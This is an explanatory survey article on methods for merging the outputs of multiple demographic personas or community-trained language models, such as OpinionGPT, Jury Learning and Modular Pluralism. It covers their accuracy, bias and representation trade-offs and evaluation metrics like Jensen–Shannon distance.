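# Merging the answers of several demographic personas into one: methods and fairness trade-offs

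## What it means to merge the answers of several demographic personas

A large language model can answer the same question several times, each time as a different demographic persona, such as a woman over 60, a German, or a conservative. Several research teams have built systems that collect these answers and combine them into one. Some of these researchers want fewer mistakes, some want less prejudice, and some want an answer that reflects a whole population. The merging rule is the procedure that combines the answers, and it determines how much each persona's answer counts.

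For example, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023), in *OpinionGPT*, asked eleven versions of Llama 2 13B, each answering as one group, "Do you believe in stricter gun laws?" The liberal version called for a national registry of guns and gun owners, a waiting period and a limit on how many guns one person may own. The conservative version called for more guns, arguing that an armed public reduces crime. The version for people over 30 described gun laws as up to the states and praised the strict laws of its own state.

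There are at least three ways to turn those three answers into one. Haller and colleagues shortened them to yes, no and yes, so a majority vote gives the label "yes". If the versions had given probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 for "yes" (invented numbers), a plain average would give a distribution of 60% yes and 40% no. Or another model could read all three texts and write a paragraph covering the registry, the deterrence argument and the case for leaving it to the states. The label drops the conservative view. The distribution keeps it as a share but leaves out the reasons for it, while the paragraph includes the reasons but may not show how many people hold them.

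Even reducing each text to a yes-or-no label can introduce errors. Across all eleven versions, the labels split six to five for "yes". But the text for old people is labelled "no" although it opens with "Yes, because". The teenagers' text is also labelled "no", though it includes a call for more thorough background checks. The German text is labelled "yes", though it includes the question of why anyone should change the laws now. Correcting these three labels changes the vote to seven to four for "yes".

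### Persona prompts and community models

The easier way to get different answers out of one model is a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person with stated traits, such as age, gender or religion. A persona output is what the model then produces, whether a label, a probability distribution or a text. The technique needs no additional training and works on models whose weights a company keeps private. Its weakness is that the model can draw only on what its training data contained about the group.

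Persona prompting has a mixed record. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) tested six Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on four American and German survey datasets. Persona prompts brought the predicted answers closer to the real ones, especially on questions that divide respondents. Traits that correlate with the answer in real survey data worked better than traits the models picked as important.

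Longer persona descriptions seem to add little. In tests on seven models, *More Is Not More* (2026) found that a single sentence naming an occupation produced most of the gain in the diversity of opinions, and that about sixty more words of demographic information added almost nothing. Diversity is also a weaker property than fidelity, since a model can produce varied opinions that nobody in the group holds. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested fidelity to individuals, using records of behavioural experiments on 208,021 participants. Telling a model a participant's age, gender, nationality and education changed its predictions of that person's responses by a standardised effect of between −0.02 and 0.02, which is practically nothing. Persona prompts may still be useful for merging, which depends more on representing groups accurately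 than individuals, but a persona's output is a poor substitute for any particular person's answer.

The alternative is a community model, which is further trained on text from one community so that its answers reflect that community's viewpoint. OpinionGPT is an early example. Haller and colleagues drew on 13 Reddit forums such as AskAGerman, where anyone may ask a question but the rules let only members of the group answer. They used post titles as the questions and the most upvoted replies as the answers, dropped texts of more than 75 words, and aimed for 20,000 pairs per group. For each of the eleven groups, they then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged base model. They had first tried retraining one smaller Llama model with a different prompt for each group, but judged from their own reading of the outputs that the separate adapters kept the groups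 more distinct.

OpinionGPT displays its answers side by side without merging them. Its makers point out that its "Germans" are Germans who post on one message board. Communities also overlap. For example, the answer for women on gun laws read as if an Australian had written it.

Which technique is better depends on the measure. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT adapters, both on the small model Phi-3 Mini, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey, a recurring international survey of social, political and religious values. For eight of ten groups, the adapters brought the shares of each answer closer to the human ones than the prompts did. Persona prompts tended to produce one stereotypical reply, while the adapters often overstated disagreement within a group. Persona prompts were better at reproducing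 which opinions go together across groups, but both techniques did badly. The simulated pattern correlated with the human one at 0.16 for persona prompts and 0.09 for adapters, whereas two random halves of the human data agree at 0.999. A larger model might well change the ranking.

### Accuracy, bias and representation

Papers on merging often don't distinguish between three aims: greater accuracy on questions that have a right answer, less biased answers, and answers that represent a population. A system can achieve any one of these without achieving the others.

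The argument that merging improves accuracy goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is right more often than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right more often than a single voter, and this advantage grows with the size of the jury. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, using a task with an answer key in which the model picks which of two stories is more like a third. They wrote 31 personas, mostly occupations and styles of reading (a taxi driver, a literary critic), and ran each on Qwen3 14B, Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-20b. A majority vote over all 93 predictions scored 75.8% on the 200 development items, against 67.7% for the best persona averaged over the three models. Some of that gain comes from pooling models. On Gemma alone, a persona described as a mediocre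 eighth-grader matched the vote of all 31. On the 400 test items, the vote scored about 70%.

The feminist critic, the postcolonial critic and the gender analyst had the three lowest scores. Upravitelev and colleagues suggest that these personas may have attended to features irrelevant to the task, or may have given valid readings that the answer key lacks. In either case, the other personas outvote them. This is desirable for a question of fact, but it is nearly the opposite of what a system meant to represent minorities should do.

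Bias tests usually reward treating groups alike. The best known, BBQ, describes a scene that leaves open who did something and checks whether the model fills the gap with a stereotype. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found that GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored between 0.95 and 1 on BBQ and a similar test. Both models rarely scored above 0.75 on questions where groups do differ, such as whether a synagogue may restrict its search for a director to Reform Jews (under American law it may). Adding an instruction to avoid bias made three larger models worse at these questions in nearly every case. With the instruction, a model that had correctly named women as overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

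A model that fails such questions may still contain information about the differences. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that models fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They tested a new two-stage prompt that first asks whether a group difference matters and then asks for a decision. They ran it on ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K2.6, using the four question sets from Wang and colleagues that concern values rather than facts. The prompt gave the best score in 28 of the 40 pairings of model and question set. This matters for merging because a system whose personas all give the same bland reply could do very well on a conventional bias test while containing no information about any group.

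Representation and accuracy can conflict. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models predict the answers of individual World Values Survey respondents in twelve countries. The most accurate model, a version of Tulu 3 70B trained further on survey answers, got 57.9% right, but its answers had half the spread of the human answers overall and only 11% of the spread for Nigeria. This is unsurprising, because giving every respondent the most common answer in their country would score 63.2%, more than any model in the study, while removing all disagreement within each country. Representing a population faithfully can also make the result less factually accurate. If a third of the population believes something false, that belief gets a third of the weight.

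### Three kinds of pluralism

"Representing a population" can mean more than one thing. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a pluralistic model might do, and later work has mostly kept its terms. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with an invented example about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In it, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access.

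- **Overton pluralism** is the aim that one answer present the range of reasonable views. Here the model would set out all three positions. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it.
- **Steerable pluralism** is the aim that a model faithfully follow a stated perspective. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it would explain that priority and reason from it.
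- **Distributional pluralism** is the aim that a model give answers with the same frequencies as a stated population. Asked many times, it would favour broad expansion in half its answers, exemptions in 30% and the status quo in 20%.

Each approach has a weakness that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. Presenting the range of reasonable answers requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor decision produces false balance. Steering a model by broad traits risks stereotyping. Matching the frequency of answers in a population reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and it requires someone to choose that population, when a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious one.

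Merging systems typically involve more than one of these. A persona prompt is meant to steer the model, and the merging rule then combines the steered outputs, usually into a distribution or an overview. The merged result can therefore look reasonable even when the steering has failed.

### Jensen–Shannon distance

Distributional pluralism needs a measure of how far a model's distribution lies from the human one. The usual choice is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, one when they share no answer. For a human distribution P and a model distribution Q, let M be their midpoint, (P + Q)/2. Then

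distance = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) ),

where KL(P‖M) is the sum over all answers of P × log₂(P/M). The quantity under the root is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which some papers report instead.

In the earlier car-free streets example, P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Suppose a model gives (0.7, 0.3, 0), so its answers never defend current access. The midpoint is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). With base-2 logarithms, the two KL terms are 0.068 and 0.156, their mean is 0.112, and the square root is 0.33. With natural logarithms the result would be 0.28, so figures from two papers can be compared only if both use the same base.

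A model with no information about the population that gave each answer one third would score 0.16, better than the model that ranked the answers correctly but eliminated the least common one. A low distance is therefore weak evidence that a model contains much information about the population, since it may simply have spread probability across the answers.

Chat models are bad at spreading probability across the range of answers people give. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that the instruction-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B matched human answer distributions less closely than the plain pretrained versions did. Across 13 such pairs, *SimBench* (2025) found that instruction training helped on questions where people agree and hurt on those where they are most divided, which are the questions that call for several personas. The problem persists in newer models. On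 the behavioural data of Binz and colleagues, the standardised gap between the plain and instruction-trained versions grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

A good overall score can also hide errors that cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% choose option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still gets the overall share right, at 50%, so its overall distance is zero. But its subgroup error, the gap between a persona's output and the real answers of the group it represents, is a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.53 for each group.

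### Four points at which outputs can be merged

Systems differ in how early they combine the personas' answers. The latest and simplest point is after each persona has chosen a final label, as in the 31-persona vote. A system can instead merge the personas' answer distributions, which preserves each persona's uncertainty in the combined result. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with predicted survey answers.

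When personas answer in text, there are two more points at which their answers can be merged. The first is during writing. A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and before each one it scores every candidate. A merging rule can combine these scores across several persona prompts, so that the personas jointly write a single text. The second is after each persona has finished its own text, when a model reads them all and writes one answer. This second method preserves the most reasoning but is the hardest to audit, because the weight each group receives depends on how the model summarises the texts, whereas a vote or an average uses an explicit formula.

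Changing the point at which answers are merged does not fix bad inputs. Wu and Bodhwani observe that reweighting cannot bring back a group that the system never included. A group that is present only as the model's guess about it is a harder problem, because nothing looks missing. Suppose a system adds a persona of an older rural woman. If her simulated answers resemble those of real older rural women, the merged answer gains information that the model's default reply lacked. If they reflect only what the model assumes such women think, the system is averaging assumptions, and its score may still improve because errors cancel or the answers are more spread out. The central question about all these systems is therefore whether merging adds representation or averages a model's assumptions about groups. Answering it requires comparing each persona's output with real answers from its group, which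 many evaluations do not attempt.

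## Jury learning: a chosen jury and its median verdict

Platforms usually train toxic-comment classifiers on ratings from paid annotators. Several annotators rate each comment, and the developer combines their ratings into one label by majority vote or averaging. The classifier then reflects the views of whoever happened to rate the comments. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing explicitly whose views the classifier reflects. Its system lets an operator, such as a community's moderator, decide which groups sit on a simulated jury of twelve and in what numbers.

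Each juror represents a real annotator who rated comments in the training data, and the model predicts that annotator's rating. This partly answers the worry that merging only averages a model's assumptions about groups, because the predictions are based on how members of each group actually rated comments, and Gordon and colleagues could compare them with ratings they had held back.

### From individual ratings to a verdict

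The first step is to train a model that predicts how a particular annotator would rate a comment nobody has rated yet, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The design borrows from recommender systems, which predict what one viewer will think of a film. The model combines learned representations of three things: the comment's text (using BERTweet, a language model for tweets), the annotator, and the groups the annotator belongs to. The group representation helps when a person has rated only a few comments, since the model can use the ratings of similar people. The annotator representation captures how that person differs from others in their groups.

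The operator then describes each seat by a single trait or a combination, such as "Black LGBTQ+ woman". The description can also depend on the comment. For example, an operator might keep six seats fixed and give the other six to women whenever a comment concerns women's rights.

Next, the system randomly draws annotators who fit the descriptions, predicts their twelve ratings and takes the mean. It repeats this 100 times with fresh draws and outputs the median of the 100 means. If the median is 1 ("slightly toxic") or more, the verdict is "toxic".

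Suppose a comment mocks women who play video games. Women in the dataset would rate it 2.0 on average and men 0.6 (invented numbers, with five trials instead of 100):

| Seats | Means of five trials | Median | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 men, 3 women | 0.82, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 1.10 | 0.95 | not toxic |
| 8 men, 4 women | 0.93, 1.01, 1.07, 1.12, 1.22 | 1.07 | toxic |
| 6 men, 6 women | 1.12, 1.21, 1.30, 1.36, 1.45 | 1.30 | toxic |

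Moving one seat flips the verdict. The system can automatically search for the smallest change that does this, which shows the operator how much a decision depends on the jury's composition. It also reports the share of trials that went the other way, which is one in five for each of the first two juries.

### How accurate the predictions are

Gordon and colleagues used a public dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five of 17,280 annotators. Two annotators rating the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether it was toxic. On 5,000 comments not used in training, the jury learning model's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment for all annotators.

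The improvement was largest where the standard classifier's error was highest. That classifier's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, while the jury model's errors were 0.65 and 0.62. In this case, modelling individuals reduced the error for both groups and nearly closed the gap between them.

Whole verdicts were harder to test because no comment had twelve ratings. Gordon and colleagues instead used 550 panels, each made up of ten annotators who had rated the same comment, and compared each panel's mean predicted rating with its mean actual rating. The average error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. This is good evidence that the model can predict what a known panel would decide. The comparison doesn't test the median over resampled juries, or juries whose makeup differs from the dataset's.

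A later replication was less favourable. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, rebuilt the jury model with a newer text encoder, ModernBERT, and ran it on five datasets. It was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on the toxicity data, which Gordon and colleagues had built it for. This may be partly because only 40% of annotators overlapped between the training and test sets for toxicity, compared with 85% to 92% for the other four datasets. A model that relies on information about individual annotators has less of it for new ones. That can't be the whole explanation, since Xu and colleagues' own model, which sends each rating through specialised subnetworks partly according to the annotator's demographics, beat every other method on the same split.

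### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to each compose a jury for a hypothetical platform, and could analyse 16 of the juries. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members found among the original dataset's annotators, 74% of whom were White. Thirteen moderators mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness as a reason for their choices, and ten prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted.

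On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's verdicts. The reversals tended to involve more contested comments. Two annotators disagreed about the reversed comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

The 13.6% can't all be attributed to the moderators' choices, because the comparison changes both the jury's composition and the model. The jury model would probably have reversed some verdicts even with the dataset's original mix of people. Running the model once with that mix would have separated the two effects.

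### What the median does to a small minority

The merging rule has two stages, which treat minorities differently. Within a jury, the rule takes the mean rating, so strength of feeling counts. If three jurors rate a comment 4 and nine rate it 0.3, the mean is 1.2 and the verdict is "toxic", although a majority vote would have gone nine to three against that verdict. If only two jurors rated it 4 and the other ten rated it 0.3, the mean would be 0.9, just too low for a "toxic" verdict.

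The median across juries discards unusual draws. Gordon and colleagues chose it because it protects the verdict from a few badly mispredicted jurors, but it also limits the influence of correct predictions about unusual people in the same way.

Suppose a group has four seats on each jury, and one in ten of its members would rate a comment 4, while everyone else, in the group and outside it, would rate it 0.95 (again, invented numbers). About 66% of juries will include nobody who would rate it 4, so their mean is 0.95. The other 34% will include at least one such person and have a mean of 1.20 or more. The median of these means is therefore 0.95, and the verdict is "not toxic". Averaging the means instead would give 1.05, which is "toxic".

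The affected people lose out here because no seat is reserved for them. If the operator reserved even one, every jury would include an affected person, every jury's mean would be at least 1.20, and so would the median. The median therefore does little harm to a minority with its own seat, but it can erase the views of one that is counted only as part of a larger group.

An operator can specify a minority on the jury only if the dataset records the relevant trait and contains enough people who have it. The interface refuses groups too small to resample. In the moderator study, Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4% of the seat descriptions because moderators had asked for more people of some combined identity than the data held. Reporting the share of dissenting juries gives some protection, because an operator who sees that 34% of juries disagreed can look into why, but an automated filter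 that uses only the verdict will miss that disagreement.

### Predicting a person or prompting with a group label

A persona prompt could fill the same jury seats without any ratings, but a prompt such as "a Hispanic woman aged 40" would produce the same prediction for everyone who fits it, apart from random variation. The jury model has a rating history for each person, so it can predict that two Hispanic women of the same age will disagree.

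Gordon and colleagues measured how much that history helped by removing the annotators' identities and leaving only their groups. The error rose from 0.61 to 0.81. Group information thus accounted for 0.09 of the 0.29-point improvement over the standard classifier, and knowing the individual accounted for the other 0.20.

Prompting alone did poorly when Xu and colleagues tried it on the same toxicity data. They asked four models to rate comments as an annotator with given demographics would. Llama 3.3 70B was off by 0.93 points on average, slightly better than the 1.05 from always predicting the dataset's mean rating. OLMo 2 13B, Mistral Nemo and QwQ-32B did worse than that baseline.

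These tests are about individual ratings, but a prompt may be good enough to estimate a group's average. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked GPT models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They compared the answers for 120 comments with ratings from at least 50 members of each group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

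A model can estimate women's average rating more accurately than one randomly chosen woman can if its bias is small compared with the disagreement among women. One woman's rating is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of that average, and its expected squared error is V, the variance of women's ratings. The model's error is its squared bias plus its own variance, which is small because its answers change little from one run to the next. Averaging the ratings of k women reduces their error to V/k, so with enough real ratings their average is more accurate than the model's estimate.

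The average of all possible juries' means depends only on the average rating in each group, so a model that estimates group averages well could supply it. But such a model can't supply the spread within each group, which determines how many juries dissent and where the median falls. Small or intersectional groups are often the ones an operator would most want to seat, but Amin and colleagues also expect the estimates to be worse for these groups, for which training data is sparse or stereotyped.

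### Whether demographic groups make good seats

Allotting seats by race or gender assumes that these traits are related to how people rate comments. They are, but only weakly. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) ran regressions on ten annotation datasets and found that annotators' characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in ratings. The highest figure was for the toxicity data behind jury learning, but it also covers attitudes and behaviour such as media habits, so demographics alone explain less. The same kind of variables explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012. The regressions were linear and ignored combinations of traits, so a more flexible model might explain somewhat more.

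A jury's composition can decide its mean verdict even though personal characteristics predict very little about any single juror, because averaging reduces the other differences between jurors. On the toxicity data, differences between comments explain about 24% of the variance, personal characteristics explain 10.6%, and neither explains the remaining 65%. If the unexplained differences are independent between people, averaging twelve jurors cuts them to about 5% of the original variance, while the effect of characteristics that all twelve share stays at 10.6%. That figure is an upper estimate of composition's effect, since real juries are mixed and a seat usually specifies only one to three traits.

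It is also unclear whether models learn anything general about groups. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings on five tasks, including offensiveness and politeness. Giving the model each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions slightly. An arbitrary ID number for each annotator improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID number made almost no further difference.

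For annotators who were not in the training data, adding demographics did not meaningfully improve predictions over using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the earlier gains came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of traits, which allowed the model to identify them individually. A jury system built this way can represent the particular Black women who rated its training data, but there is much less reason to think it represents Black women on the platform who never rated anything.

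If demographic traits predict ratings poorly, values might predict them better. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro infer a person's values from some of their past ratings and write a short description of those values. A trained version of Gemma 2 9B then used the description to predict the person's other ratings.

To form groups, Sorensen and colleagues took 100 of these profiles and searched for the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings when each person was assigned to the closest fit. They compared the resulting clusters with the most predictive single demographic variable in each dataset:

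- On DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, two clusters predicted ratings better than the rater's country.
- On a sample of the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues used, four clusters did better than religiosity.
- On OpinionQA, a set of American survey answers, four clusters did better than political ideology.

Sorensen (2025) calls the clusters "far more predictive than demographic groupings of the same size" in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a doctoral dissertation that includes this work.

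The comparison gives the clusters an advantage, however, because the method assigns people to them based on how they have already rated similar items, whereas a person's country or religion is known before they rate anything. The comparison also tests the clusters against only one demographic variable at a time. On OpinionQA, all the demographic variables together were more informative than the individual value profiles, mostly because they include political affiliation, and the clusters largely reproduced the split between liberals and conservatives. On DICES, the clusters cut across every demographic group, which is better evidence that demographics had missed something.

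Value clusters would also be an odd basis for jury seats. The two DICES clusters mostly separate people with a high tolerance for offensive language from people with a low one, so an operator who gives eight seats to the low-tolerance cluster comes close to choosing the verdict. Demographic groups predict their members' judgments less well, but the operator can defend a demographic seat for reasons that don't depend on the outcome, such as that the comments target that group. The moderators in the jury study gave such reasons, citing relevant experience and past harm.

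### Combining four prompts for one persona

More recent work on toxicity has returned to prompting and aims to make each persona more reliable. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi, 2026) tested eight personas, each a combination of race and gender, on predicting whether annotators from that group would call a social media post offensive. It used eight models, all well behind the current frontier: Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 at 14 and 32 billion, and a version of each trained further to reason step by step.

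Each model judged every post under four prompts. The default prompt includes no persona. The persona prompt is an instruction to imagine how a person of the given race and gender would feel about the post. For the optimised persona prompt, GPT-4o repeatedly rewrites that instruction to improve accuracy on sample posts from that group. The value-profile prompt replaces the group label with a description of values that Gemini 1.5 Pro inferred from 14 rated examples. No prompt was best in every case, and the prompts often failed on different posts.

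Atil and colleagues therefore merged the four yes-or-no answers with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two classes. Four binary answers can form only 16 patterns, so the classifier in effect learns which patterns mean "offensive" for each persona and model. They trained it on 20% of each group's data. Unlike a weighted vote, which gives each prompt a fixed influence, the classifier can learn, for instance, to rely on the value profile only when the other prompts disagree.

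The learned ensemble was the best method overall and was significantly better than the default prompt in 58 of 64 model-persona pairs. Atil and colleagues' pairwise counts include several exceptions to their claim that it beats the single prompts in all cases. The table gives the number of models, out of eight, for which the ensemble was significantly better than each prompt.

| Persona | Default | Persona | Optimised persona | Value profile |
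|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| White men | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Asian women | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Asian men | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Hispanic women | 3 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Hispanic men | 8 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Black women | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Native men | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The ensemble helped White personas most consistently. For Hispanic women, it beat the default prompt in only three models, so using personas had no clear benefit in the other five. Hispanic women annotators called 65% of posts offensive, the highest rate of any group, yet the persona prompts made the models answer "not offensive" more often. The value profile was significantly worse than the default in six models, so the ensemble's eight wins over it are less impressive. With Qwen 2.5 14B, the ensemble raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed posts against false alarms, from 0.63 to 0.75 for Asian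 men but only from 0.77 to 0.78 for Hispanic women.

For Black women, the ensemble always beat the default but beat the value profile in only two models. Small sample size may partly explain the weak results for Native men. The dataset has only 471 examples for them, compared with about 32,000 each for White men and White women, so the ensemble had fewer than 100 to learn from and the test could easily have missed a modest gain. This explanation doesn't apply to Black or Hispanic women, who have more than 4,000 examples each.

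This ensemble merges several attempts at one persona, not answers from different personas. Its output could fill a seat on a jury, but an operator would still have to allot the seats and choose a rule for merging the jurors' answers. It also needs ratings from every group it simulates, so, like the jury, it depends on who was in the dataset. Atil and colleagues included only groups with more than 400 examples and tested no non-binary personas, although non-binary people were the group whose share the moderators had increased most.

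## Modular Pluralism: one model summarises the comments of several community models

A simulated jury returns a rating without the jurors' reasons, but merging texts can preserve them. In *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024), several community models each comment on the same question, and a larger main model turns the comments into one answer.

The arrangement suits main models whose weights are private. Outsiders can't retrain such a model when it neglects a community, but they can train a small model on that community's writing and add the small model's comments to the main model's prompt. Feng and colleagues estimate that six community models of 7 billion parameters together add about 10% to the computation of a main model with 405 billion.

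### Six community models and three merging rules

The six community models are copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model. Feng and colleagues further trained three copies on news and three on social media posts, using a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning collection of each. Each copy was trained for one pass through its collection. These communities are political rather than demographic, and a model trained on news presumably learns more about how journalists write than about what their readers think.

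The main model can use the comments in three ways. It can summarise all six. It can pick the comment that best reflects a stated attribute, such as a political party, and base its answer on that comment. Or, for a multiple-choice question, it can answer six times, once after reading each comment, and the system then combines the six distributions in a linear pool. The weights can follow population shares, such as the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents, but the experiments weighted the distributions equally by default.

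Selecting and averaging both improved on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) alone. Selecting raised its accuracy at naming a demographic group's most common survey answer from 53.1% to 56.4%. Averaging reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance between its answers and national survey results from 0.44 to 0.32. Part of the gain from averaging may come from spreading probability more widely, since davinci-002, an OpenAI model without chat training, scored 0.36 without any community models.

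The method assigns no weights to the comments. The main model receives the question, the six comments and the instruction "Please comment on a given situation with the help of the following passages." The instruction doesn't require the model to include every comment, give each one equal space or name the community each view came from.

### Gains in value coverage

Feng and colleagues tested the summaries on 3,132 situations from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists the values, rights and duties relevant to each situation. For example, it lists free speech for "taking down 4chan", an anonymous message board known for harassment and hate speech. For each listed value, they used an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, to check whether any sentence in the summary implied the value's explanation. Coverage is the share of listed values that pass this check.

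Most main models covered more values as summarisers than alone. Llama 3 8B covered 21.3% alone, 31.1% with an instruction to reflect diverse perspectives, and 38.8% when it summarised the six comments. Llama 2 13B rose from 17.1% to 29.4%, and Llama 2 70B from 19.3% to 36.3%. Only the chat version of Llama 2 7B fell, from 16.8% to 15.0%, possibly because it was too weak to combine six passages.

The percentages depend heavily on the entailment model. ChatGPT's summaries covered 29.0% of the values according to the original entailment model and 54.9% according to a different one. With the different model, the summaries still did much better than ChatGPT alone, so the comparison between systems is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

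Five annotators also compared 100 pairs of answers produced with ChatGPT as the main model, and chose the one that better reflected pluralistic values. The strongest alternative was again instructing the model to reflect diverse perspectives. The summary's win rate was 45.8% higher than that alternative's when the annotators judged and 16.5% higher when GPT-4 did. Agreement among the annotators was moderate. They judged how pluralistic an answer looked, not whether it represented their own views.

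Coverage has two further weaknesses. A language model wrote the list of values and human annotators checked it. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) warn in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* that this list may lean towards the values of majority groups. Coverage also doesn't measure what else an answer contains, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend pairing it with validity, the share of an answer's views that people support. If people hold five views on a question and an answer presents ten, including four of those five, its coverage is 80% but its validity is 40%. Feng and colleagues didn't measure validity.

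### What the summary keeps and what it adds

Modular Pluralism measured how faithful the final answer was to the comments. A comment counted as covered if it implied at least one sentence of the answer, and a sentence counted as new if no comment implied it. On average, the answers covered 51.2% of the comments, or about three of the six, and 33.8% of their sentences were new. Comments from the social media models were covered more often (57.7%) than those from the news models (44.7%). There was no significant bias against the left, the centre or the right.

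These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that the summary represents all six communities. One matching sentence is a lenient test for a comment that can run to several hundred words, and about half the comments failed it. The matching sentence may not be distinctive either, since almost any comment on putting down an injured animal implies that the decision is difficult.

The test can also make the summary look less faithful than it is. Suppose the main model combines two communities' points in one sentence, such as "some value free speech, while others fear harassment". Neither comment implies the whole sentence, so the test may record two missing comments and one new sentence, even though the model left nothing out and made nothing up.

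New content may improve an answer. Llama 3 8B and ChatGPT, which Feng and colleagues count among the stronger models, covered more of the comments and also added more content of their own. In the example about an injured animal, all six community models accepted euthanasia in at least some circumstances. The main model added that some people "may believe that all living creatures have a right to live". Many people hold that view, so including it arguably improves the answer. But no community model supplied it, and a reader who knew how the system worked would probably assume that one had.

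The 4chan example shows that a minority view may or may not survive the summary. The argument that a ban could backfire by driving users to more hidden places appeared in only one community model's comment. The final text includes it, although a majority vote would have discarded it. The text leaves out another point made in only one comment, that people had also used the site to find solutions after natural disasters. It also adds a claim about growing polarisation that appears in none of the comments.

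The comments differ less than their political labels suggest. At least three of the six comments about 4chan weigh free speech against harm without taking a clear side. If the community models already write balanced overviews, a summary of their comments may add little to a single model's overview.

Minority views are probably represented less well in summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 real opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life, and asked participants whether theirs was a minority opinion. Every model tested wrote summaries that represented the minority opinions less well than the others. The order of the texts may also matter, since *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that position bias can leave speakers under-represented because of when they speak. Shuffling the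 comments for each question would at least spread this error across the communities.

A better prompt may reduce the problem. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, made opinion summaries fairer, especially with larger models, by framing the prompt in terms of frequencies. Smaller models may fail at the intermediate step of extracting those frequencies, according to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026). Even a perfect count would have limited value here, because the number of community models that express an opinion, out of six, doesn't show how many people hold it.

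### Adding an Asian or African community model

The main attraction of a modular system is that a developer can fill a gap by adding a model. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained one model per continent on descriptions of cultural norms, then added either the Asian or the African model to the original six. Adding the Asian model reduced the system's Jensen–Shannon distance from survey answers in Japan and India by an average of 5.2%. Adding the African model reduced it by 6.7% for Nigeria and Kenya. Results for other countries stayed about the same. A typical distance in this study is 0.3, so these reductions amount to about 0.02.

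This test averaged distributions, so under equal weighting the seventh model was guaranteed a seventh of the influence. A comment has no guaranteed share of a summary, so the result is weak evidence that adding a community would change a written answer.

Another experiment, with ChatGPT as the main model, did use summaries. Replacing the six political models with the continental ones lowered value coverage from 29.0% to 25.8%, while mixing the two sets raised it to 37.8%. A mixed pool seems to supply more varied material. But coverage is measured against a general list of values, so the gain doesn't show that Asian or African views in particular reached the final text.

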